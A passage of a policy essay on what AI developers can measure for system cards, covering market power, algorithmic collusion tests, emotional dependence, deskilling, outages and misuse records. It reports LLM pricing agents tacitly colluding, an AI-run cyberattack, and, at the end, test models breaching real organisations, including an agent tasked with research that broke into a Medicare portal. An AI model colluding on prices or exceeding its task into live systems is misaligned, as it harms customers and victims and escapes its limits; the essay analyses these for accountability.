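Even a developer with good figures on its market power would have strong reasons to keep them out of a system card. In a US federal court, a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it. Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in 2025 over ChatGPT's place in the iPhone's software, and the case depends partly on OpenAI's share of the chatbot market. If OpenAI had called itself dominant in a system card, xAI's lawyers could have used that as evidence.

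Large technology companies are already careful how they write about market power. In the US government's search case against Google, the judge found in 2024 that the company had trained its employees not to create "bad" evidence. Lawyers reviewing a system card before each release would apply the same caution. If a card did not mention market power, readers could not tell whether the company had none, had never looked, or had left it out on legal advice.

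### What competition authorities have found

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order companies to answer questions and hand over documents without accusing anyone of an offence. In January 2024, the FTC used that power to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. Together the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and the three cloud companies also develop their own AI models, the FTC notes.

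The FTC published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Staff found that the deals gave the cloud companies, to varying degrees, "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" (quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships*, 2025). Tech Monitor reports that the exclusivity terms make it harder for a developer to change cloud provider or use several at once. The cloud companies may also see sensitive technical and business information from developers that compete with them.

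Anthropic and OpenAI each knew the terms of their own deals, but neither could compare all three sets of contracts, as the FTC did. Readers cannot check all of the FTC's comparison because the agency published a redacted version of the report. Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, partly disagreed with the report in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

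Compulsory powers are also slow. The FTC's data run to September 2024, before most of the revenue growth that made Anthropic a large company.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has examined the same deals. In April 2024 it counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments in foundation models involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. Foundation models are the general-purpose models on which other products run. The CMA worried that a few firms could control the inputs developers need, and that companies already strong in search or office software could steer people towards their own AI.

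The CMA had less success with individual deals. It could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic as a merger, because the companies' British sales and market share fell below the legal thresholds. In March 2025, after more than a year, it decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not enough control to permit a merger review. These cases show that an authority able to demand documents may lack the power to act on them, and neither decision established that the partnership was harmless.

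In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta, which had barred other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business tools while keeping its own assistant in the app. In February 2026 the Commission set out its preliminary view that this broke competition rules and said it intended to order interim measures. The ban restricted rivals' distribution and would not have changed how Meta's own assistant scored on any test. In December 2025 the Commission also opened a separate investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content for its AI services on unfair terms.

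### What a share offering brings out

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe its competitors in a prospectus and disclose any customer that supplies 10% or more of its revenue, though it need not name the customer. Investors can sue over material misstatements and omissions, so a prospectus has a stronger check on the company's incentives than a system card does. That check comes mainly from auditors and the threat of lawsuits, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

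Anthropic filed that registration on 26 October. McEachran (2026) reports in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, and that 47% of sales that year went through Amazon and Google. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue, and the five largest together supplied about a quarter. The share of sales going through cloud companies barely changed, at 48%.

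Amazon, Google and Microsoft have several kinds of leverage over Anthropic. They run the marketplaces that resell its models, and they are also its investors, computing suppliers and competitors (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). A draft of the prospectus put Anthropic's computing commitments over seven to ten years at $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google, it must pay the difference, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

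Most of these disclosures concern other companies' power over Anthropic, because investors want to know what could hurt its revenue. They contain less about Anthropic's power over its customers, and some of that suggests this power is weak. For example, many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A company has good legal reason to stress this in a prospectus, since investors are much more likely to sue over an omitted risk than an overstated one. It would also help Anthropic's lawyers in an antitrust case.

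Other figures are harder to slant. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, yet those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. Buyers tend to tolerate price rises on things that make up a tiny part of their costs, so this is some evidence that Anthropic could charge more.

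Anthropic also tries to lock in customers by offering lower rates to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, equal to about four months of revenue at the pace of the first half. That is modest, but if it grew to two years of revenue, a rival with a better model would find many of the best customers already committed.

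OpenAI has disclosed much less. It submitted its own registration confidentially in June, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). The offering has since slipped to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). US rules require a company to make a confidential filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, so OpenAI can keep its customer figures private until then. Because OpenAI decides when to sell shares, it also controls when this disclosure duty begins.

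### Mechanisms that a developer can test

Some of the ways AI could weaken competition show up in a model's behaviour, and a developer can test for them before release. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) studied whether pricing agents would avoid competing with each other. Two agents built on GPT-4 each sold a product in a simulated market. In every round, each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, set a new price, and left notes for its next turn. The agents could not send each other messages, and nobody told them to collude.

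The agents nevertheless settled on prices above the competitive level, which cost the simulated customers money. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices, which were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. In their notes, agents wrote about wanting to avoid a price war.

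A developer could repeat this test for each new model and report how far prices rise towards the level a monopolist would choose. For example, if the competitive price is $10, the monopoly price is $14 and the agents settle on $13, prices have risen three quarters of the way. The developer could also report which instructions push prices up, so that shops using the model could avoid them.

Later experiments have found more elaborate behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes one in which simulated firms run by language models, selling several goods and remembering earlier rounds, divided the market by specialising in different products without communicating directly. It also describes "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers each learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, and buyers lose out without any agreement between them. A developer can test its shopping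 agent for such a bias, such as favouring the first product in a list, but how much buyers lose depends on how sellers and platforms exploit it.

Moving from simulation to a real market is difficult for a similar reason. Economists who studied German petrol stations found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. A model's developer may not know which shops use it to set prices, and is even less likely to know what their competitors use. Real competitors may also use models from different companies, a kind of market that *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) covers. Testing a model only against copies of itself would miss those combinations.

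Self-preference, in which an assistant favours its maker's products, is easier to test. A tester could ask the assistant 1,000 shopping questions, each offering two products with identical descriptions, and attach the maker's brand to one of the two at random. An unbiased assistant would choose the maker's brand about 500 times, rarely more than about 30 above or below that, so a count of 560 would be good evidence of bias. Kran and colleagues included a section on self-preference in DarkBench, a set of test questions they published in 2025, and found that some chatbots favoured their developers' products.

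The result would belong in a system card because it meets all four conditions for a credible measurement. The developer can observe the behaviour, outsiders can cheaply repeat the test on the public product, this gives the developer a reason to report honestly, and the bias comes from the assistant and its instructions. The result would not cover other ways of steering users, such as putting the company's assistant behind the largest button on a phone or keeping rivals out of the app altogether.

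### Dividing the work

A card could reasonably include the self-preference and pricing tests and a short statement of the developer's exclusivity terms. The statement would list any promise by the developer, a cloud partner or a large customer to avoid or limit dealings with a rival, how long the promise lasts, and roughly how much revenue it covers. The developer has all of this in its contracts. It would object that some terms are confidential, but a regulator could let it withhold names and prices while requiring it to disclose that a restriction exists. Since these terms concern the company rather than a particular model and change with its contracts, an annual company-wide report would suit them better than a new section in each model's card.

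An authority would have to collect the data on market shares, rivals' contracts and customers' alternatives. It could require the main developers, cloud companies and application makers to report sales for the same quarter, including how each application divides its requests between models. It could then calculate the index separately for each layer and publish the totals without revealing any firm's customers. To learn about switching, it would have to ask a sample of buyers what they would do if their model cost 10% more, and check their answers against what happened after real price changes, because buyers often say they would leave and then stay.

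## Dependence on AI, personal and economic

Dependence on AI means relying on a product so much that losing it, or having it fail, would do harm. A person may rely on a chatbot for comfort and companionship. A worker or student may lose a skill, or never learn it, because a model does the work. A firm, or most of an industry, may run on a few suppliers' models and be unable to operate without them. Buyers who stay with a model after a price rise may do so because they need it.

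| Form of dependence | What the developer has | What it lacks | Who has the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Conversations, time spent, ratings | Life outside the chat, use of rival products, why people left | Users, their families and doctors; survey researchers |
| Loss of skill | The tasks people hand over | How well they work without AI, now and before | Employers, schools, hospitals |
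| Reliance of firms and sectors | Its direct customers and their usage | Its resellers' customers, everyone's fallback plans | Each firm; in EU finance, supervisors too |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both measured signs of emotional reliance on their products, using records that outsiders don't have, and both have published unflattering results. Emotional reliance is therefore the strongest counterexample to the view that developers cannot or will not measure their products' effects on people.

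### Emotional reliance in the developers' records

OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on the first large study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, so nobody had to read them. Each classifier was a language model prompted with a set question, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. The study concentrated on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud. It compared a random sample of them with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

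Among roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never. The top tenth showed emotional signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden these people. The company could also follow the same accounts for three months, and found a small group whose emotional use was growing and another whose use was shrinking.

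OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave rates for ChatGPT as a whole. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. About 0.15%, including some of the same users, had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. A survey of 2,000 users would be expected to include about three people from a group that size.

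*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's nearest equivalent, covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", defined as a user coming away with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or having acted against their own values. Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion, made up 0.076% of the total, or about one in 1,300. The study also rated reliance, and at the severe end users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

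No outsider could have produced these figures, but they depend heavily on choices the companies made. OpenAI wrote its own definition of unhealthy attachment, and it warns that its estimates may change materially and may not be comparable with later ones. Because unhealthy attachment is so rare, a small change in the detector can greatly change the measured rate. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are unhealthily attached. A detector that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 70 other people would give a rate of 0.15%. A stricter one that catches 50 and wrongly flags 20 would give 0.07%. Both detectors are defensible, and a company could halve its published rate by switching from the first to the second.

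The two companies also count different things, since OpenAI's figure is a share of people and Anthropic's is a share of conversations. Anthropic's 0.076% comes to 1,140 conversations, which could belong to 1,140 people or to 114 people with ten each. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how many people were involved because they examined each conversation in isolation. They published their classification prompts, so another developer could apply the same test to its own users.

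Little of this appears in a system card. In OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 card, the score for "emotional reliance" rises from 0.507 for the August version of the model to 0.976 for the October version. The score is the share of the model's replies that complied with OpenAI's rules in deliberately difficult test conversations. It could stay at 0.976 while the number of dependent users doubled, for instance because more lonely people had signed up. OpenAI has added the test to its standard checks for new models, but it has not promised to keep publishing the 0.15% figure.

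### What the chatbot causes

Usage records cannot separate a chatbot's effects from the circumstances that led someone to use it. Phang and colleagues say they lacked the information to tell whether growing emotional use came from the model's behaviour or from events in the user's life. They therefore joined a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more emotionally engaging one, and to discuss a personal topic, an impersonal topic or one of their own choice each day.

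People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This result attracted the most attention, but the trial doesn't establish that the extra time caused it, because participants chose how long to chat. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more because of the breakup. Loneliness fell slightly across all participants. The cause of that change is also uncertain, because every group used a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain it.

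The trial supports causal claims about what it randomised. People with the engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.35 for people who typed, so the engaging voice increased use by about 42%. The finding that voice users were less dependent than typists is less certain, because it compares people who spent the same amount of time chatting. At six minutes a day, that means comparing a typical voice user with an unusually keen typist, who may have been more prone to dependence anyway.

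Results can also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companion chatbots, describes a study in which people who texted an AI companion every day got less relief from loneliness than people who texted a randomly chosen human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may account for some of the difference. A chatbot can relieve loneliness more than no contact but less than texting a stranger, and a developer that tests only versions of its own product will not detect either effect.

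### People the logs lose

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. A company can see that such users' accounts became inactive, but it can't see whether they got better, got worse or found a partner, and it can't distinguish them from customers who moved to a rival. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. However, the study was observational, and nearly two thirds of the original participants didn't return. The statistical correction for their absence rests on assumptions about why they didn't.

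Surveys of the general public also include people who use several products or none. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on a poll of about 2,000 people in Britain. A third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 5% had used bots designed as friends or romantic partners, according to GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*. The 33% figure is much higher than OpenAI's 0.15% mostly because the poll counted any emotional use over a year, while OpenAI counted signs of trouble in a week. Most emotional use may be harmless, but the poll cannot establish this because it relies on self-reports, and the most dependent people may be the least willing to admit their dependence.

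The obvious remedy is to link surveys to usage records, with the users' consent. OpenAI did this and found that users who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often. However, only about 400 people had both answered the survey and held enough conversations in English. Independent researchers can rarely do such studies. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes service providers' data as "hard-to-access", and legal rights to such data are only beginning to help.

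### Why a finding of dependence is expensive

People who feel attached to a chatbot are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, and business customers pay by the amount they use. Some of a developer's best customers may therefore be dependent on its product, and reducing that dependence can make the product less popular. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trained its next model on those ratings alone could unintentionally make the problem worse.

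OpenAI has faced this trade-off in public. The Decoder contrasts the October safeguards with the company's earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. Two weeks before OpenAI published its figures, chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a post quoted by HODL FM that restrictions meant to protect mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Families have also sued OpenAI over suicides, and an internal finding that users were dependent could help their case.

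More chat does not always mean more profit, because a subscriber on a flat monthly rate who talks twice as long costs more to serve and pays the same. A reputation for harming vulnerable people is also bad for business. And the companies did publish on the subject rather than stay silent.

OpenAI gave its rates in the same post that announced an 80% fall in undesired replies to emotionally reliant users, and a problem is easier to disclose together with its remedy. Anthropic went further. Sharma and colleagues reported that the potential for disempowerment had increased between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. They said that they could not explain the increase and that a new model might be part of the reason. Their report is hard to reconcile with the view that developers only release good news.

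The incentive probably influences a company's choice of studies more than the numbers it reports. Adding a tenth group with no chatbot to the OpenAI and MIT trial would have shown whether a month of ChatGPT makes people lonelier. At the trial's rate of $100 per person who finished, paying a group of average size would have cost about $11,000. The researchers may have had good scientific reasons to compare versions of the product instead, but nobody outside the company could have added that group.

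### Skills, with the AI switched off

Developers know much less about what their users can do unaided. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, is the most detailed public record of the work people hand to a model. The January 2026 edition drew on about a million Claude.ai conversations and a million transcripts from Anthropic's programming interface, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026). Anthropic chose five things for Claude to rate: the complexity of the task, the skill of the user and the AI, the purpose, Claude's autonomy, and Claude's own success.

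Autonomy is the closest measure of dependence, but an accountant who delegates a reconciliation to save an hour and a trainee who doesn't know how to do one may leave identical transcripts. The index also covers only Claude.ai and Anthropic's own interface, so it leaves out use through the cloud companies that resell Claude, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's sales. In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it had "previously lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions", and it has started a survey of users about their work.

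The disempowerment study's definition mostly excludes lost skills. For example, Sharma and colleagues don't count a navigator as disempowered if they have GPS but can no longer steer by the stars. That is reasonable for studying whether people act on their own values, but for dependence, the important question is what happens to the navigator when the GPS fails.

Measuring dependence on AI requires testing people without it, ideally against a record of how they did before. Colonoscopy allows this comparison because hospitals record how often doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to highlight suspicious tissue. In the three months before the tool was introduced,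 the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the tool, which is 60 fewer patients in every 1,000. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that constant exposure to AI may leave clinicians less motivated and less focused.

The study compared doctors before and after they got the tool, with no group who never got it, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may just have been busier. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) therefore treats the result as a signal to follow up, not as proof.

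A Norwegian trial followed up the Polish study and found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial used a slightly different measure, the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

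| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a sizeable loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so practice during the study could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

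Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned with an AI tool later did better than those who had learned without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. None of the three colonoscopy studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI and then tested them all unaided, a design that would support a firm causal claim.

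Hamsa Bastani and colleagues used that design in an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, published in 2025. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one, then scored 17% lower on an exam that everyone sat without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice and scored almost as well on the exam as students without a chatbot. Because the chatbot's design affected the exam results, a developer could run the same experiment on its own tutoring mode before release and report the results in the system card. Those results would cover only a few weeks of mathematics in one set of schools, so they would not predict how ten years of AI use affects a profession.

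### Supplier registers in finance

For firms and sectors, the missing information is mostly about contracts, and regulators can demand it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for information technology services. Firms must mark the contracts that support a critical or important function, such as payments. For each of these, they must also record how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether the firm has an exit plan, and which subcontractors the service depends on.

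Each firm submits its register to its national supervisor, which passes it to the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. Every entry identifies the supplier by a standard code, so the authorities can match entries across registers and count how many firms rely on the same company, including firms that use it indirectly through another supplier. They then designate the suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system and oversee them directly. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

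A similar register would do much to solve the hospital problem described earlier. If each hospital had to name the models behind its patient-record system, a health ministry could count them, even where hospitals got the models through a software firm.

DORA also has gaps in its coverage of AI. A bank need not list the model underlying its AI assistant unless it classes the assistant as supporting a critical function, and there is no contract to register when staff paste work into personal ChatGPT accounts. The bank also assesses its own ability to switch providers, and it has some incentive to rate it optimistically. The register shows who supplies whom, but a supervisor would have to make a bank's staff process loans by hand for a week to find out whether they could.

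The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, has pressed for better information of this kind. In November 2024 it listed reliance on a few outside suppliers among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. In October 2025 it found that most of the work authorities do to monitor AI use was at an early stage, with gaps in the data and no common definitions. The FSB can recommend what to measure but cannot order banks or developers to hand over records.

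### When the service fails

An outage is the closest thing to an experiment on an entire economy's dependence on AI. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of each other. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) reports that several Claude models slowed sharply at 15:23 Central European time and recovered at 18:16, while ChatGPT had trouble from 16:43 to 18:55. A firm that kept ChatGPT as its backup for Claude therefore had problems with both for 93 minutes. None of the companies gave a clear cause, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026). The services may share a cloud or network supplier that failed, or users switching from one may have overloaded the next.

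The effect was measured by counting complaints. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 in the United States for ChatGPT. Complaints show that people noticed, but not what they lost. Comparing counts over time can also mislead. *AI risk surface has shifted* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that the measurement company Ookla counted six disruption days across four AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Ookla defines a disruption day as one on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. But it calculated the usual number from the whole period, so a fast-growing service would pass the threshold more easily towards the end, even if it had become no less reliable.

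Stock markets provide a better measure because they record every trade. Researchers at Singapore Management University found that trading volume in the United States fell during ChatGPT outages by roughly 10% of its average level. *Generative AI and the stock market*, from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, reports that they used eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. The outages came on different days and at different times, and the researchers checked that no other services had failed at the same moment, which supports the claim that the outages caused the fall in trading. The Financial Stability Board has cited the study as an example of how to measure AI's effect on markets. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* finds a smaller drop of 5.6% among retail investors, who trade for themselves.

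These results are good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that they depended on it, because somebody who waits an hour to trade may lose nothing. A longer interruption is more informative, and Italy had one in 2023, when OpenAI blocked users there for about four weeks after an order from the national data protection authority. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to study 88,022 software developers and estimates that access to ChatGPT raised their productivity by 6.4%. An earlier study of the same ban, over a shorter period, found no significant overall effect, and less experienced programmers produced more and better work without the chatbot. Both results concern the ChatGPT of early 2023. Programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, so a four-week ban would presumably disrupt their work more.

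No developer would cut off a country's access to AI for a month to measure its dependence. Researchers can ask volunteers to go without, as in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers. For hospitals or banks, accidental outages will remain the main source of evidence. The developer knows which models failed, in which regions, and when, to the minute. If it published this information after each outage, a health ministry could compare it with hospitals' records of cancelled appointments and delayed scans, and see which hospitals had kept a way of working without the model.

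## Misuse and damage that only outsiders see

A developer has records of what people asked its model to do, but banks and police hold the records of what victims lost. Tests before release produce neither kind of record, and both are needed to measure the harm from misuse.

### What a developer sees of misuse

When a company hosts its own model, every request passes through its computers. It can search those requests for signs of fraud or hacking, connect them to an account and ban it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud.

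The logs are especially informative when the model works as an agent, because they then contain the attack itself as well as the request for help. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had thwarted the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). It said the attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. The police would have had to piece that campaign together from victims in different places, most of whom had lost nothing and had no reason to report anything.

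A threat report describes a selection of the cases that the developer caught. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. Those could be most of the malicious networks using its models or 1% of them. If the count doubled, readers could not tell whether misuse had grown or detection had improved.

Some misuse never appears in the developer's logs. Anyone can run a downloadable model on their own machine, and its developer gets no record of what they do with it. Cloud companies that resell a model hold some of the records of its use. If someone splits a job between several companies' models, each company sees only part of it, and that part may look innocent. Even on its own service, a developer rarely learns whether a fraud succeeded, who the victim was or how much money was lost.

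Investigators who start from the damage, by contrast, may not know which model was used. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 Google found that hackers had used a language model to discover an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google disrupted the operation before it did any damage. It did not name the model, saying only that it was most likely neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a later campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google traced it to a suspected criminal group that had broken into an organisation's cloud systems.

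### What the victims' side records

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. These complaints accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. The average loss was about $40,000 in the AI complaints and $21,000 overall.

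Part of this gap may reflect which frauds people connect with AI, so the gap doesn't show that AI doubles the damage a fraud does. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts AI-related losses from investment scams at $632 million, or 71% of the AI total. Investment scams made up only about 41% of losses overall, based on the $8.6 billion reported by IC3, the complaint centre.

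The FBI says the AI figures could be too low. A complaint counts only if the victim noticed the AI and mentioned it, so the count probably misses the most convincing fakes. But some victims will blame AI for ordinary lies. Someone who has heard a cloned voice on the phone usually can't know whose model produced it, so nobody can divide the $893 million among developers. Figures in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* show that total complaints rose by 17% from 2024, but the FBI has no earlier AI count, so it can't yet show a trend in AI complaints.

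Banks see many frauds that are never reported to the police, but their records describe the payment and rarely the software used to deceive the victim. A simple label would help, and in November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, asked banks to include a set phrase in their suspicious activity reports when they suspected a deepfake.

Hospitals record injuries in detail but may not know that a chatbot was involved. In 2025, American doctors described a man who had poisoned himself with bromide. He said he had first consulted ChatGPT about cutting salt from his diet. The doctors had his blood tests but not his conversation, so they could not establish what ChatGPT had told him.

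Schools mostly learn of cases that a student or parent reports. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, surveyed students instead and found that 15% knew of a sexually explicit deepfake of someone connected with their school in the 2023–24 school year. That suggests the problem is common, but the figure isn't a count of victims, because hundreds of students may know about the same image.

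Child-protection bodies can often measure misuse without a developer's help, because the images themselves are evidence of it. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove images of child sexual abuse online, confirmed 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count covers only what the analysts found, and some of the rise may reflect where they looked, though that could hardly explain a 260-fold increase. The IWF has warned since 2023 that offenders can make such material offline with downloadable models, in which case the developer has no logs to search.

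In January 2026 outsiders measured misuse that the developer could have counted itself. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times, which counted only sexualised images of women, estimated at least 1.8 million over nine days.

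The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. Both estimates also leave out anything that people made privately in Grok's own app, though xAI had the records to count the public and private images together. The IWF found criminal images of girls on a dark web forum, but the evidence that they were made with Grok was the forum users' own claim.

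### Estimating the cases on neither list

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one netful, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same method can estimate frauds that nobody recorded. Say a developer's logs hold 200 frauds from one year, banks recorded 300, and 20 appear on both lists. The developer has 20 of the banks' 300, or one in 15. If it also caught one in 15 of all frauds, its 200 imply a total of 3,000:

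200 × 300 / 20 = 3,000

The two lists together contain 480 different frauds, so about 2,520 of the estimated 3,000 are on neither. Neither the developer nor the banks could have worked this out from their own list alone. The developer's list, for example, could have 200 entries whether the total was 250 or 250,000. The estimate depends on how many frauds appear on both lists. With 40 matches instead of 20, the estimated total would be 1,500, and with 10 it would be 6,000. Because 20 is a small number of matches, the uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 for the total.

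The calculation also assumes that both lists cover the same kind of fraud in the same place and year, that every entry is a real fraud, and that the clerks comparing the lists find every match. If they found only 20 of 40 matches, they would estimate 3,000 frauds when the true figure was 1,500.

The assumption most likely to fail is that appearing on one list doesn't make a fraud more likely to appear on the other. Both sides probably notice large frauds, which makes the estimate too low. The table below gives an example with the same 200, 300 and 20 entries.

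| Frauds | True number | In the developer's logs | In the banks' records | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 200 | 40 | 60 | 12 |
| Small | 4,800 | 160 | 240 | 8 |
| All | 5,000 | 200 | 300 | 20 |

The combined lists still give 3,000, although the true total is 5,000. Analysing large and small frauds separately gives the right answer, but only if the analyst knows that size matters and both lists record it.

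The banks' list includes frauds that people committed with other companies' models, so the estimate of 3,000 frauds covers those too, provided banks catch them at the same rate. It also covers frauds that involved no AI, if the list includes any. The developer could learn how many frauds involved its own model only if the banks knew which model each fraudster used.

### When models under test did the damage

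In the summer of 2026, a developer and a victim compared their records after models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Nobody had asked the models to attack those organisations. In most cases, developers were running exercises to measure hacking ability, with the usual safeguards switched off, and the models reached the live internet. The breach of an Australian Medicare portal instead began with an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending.

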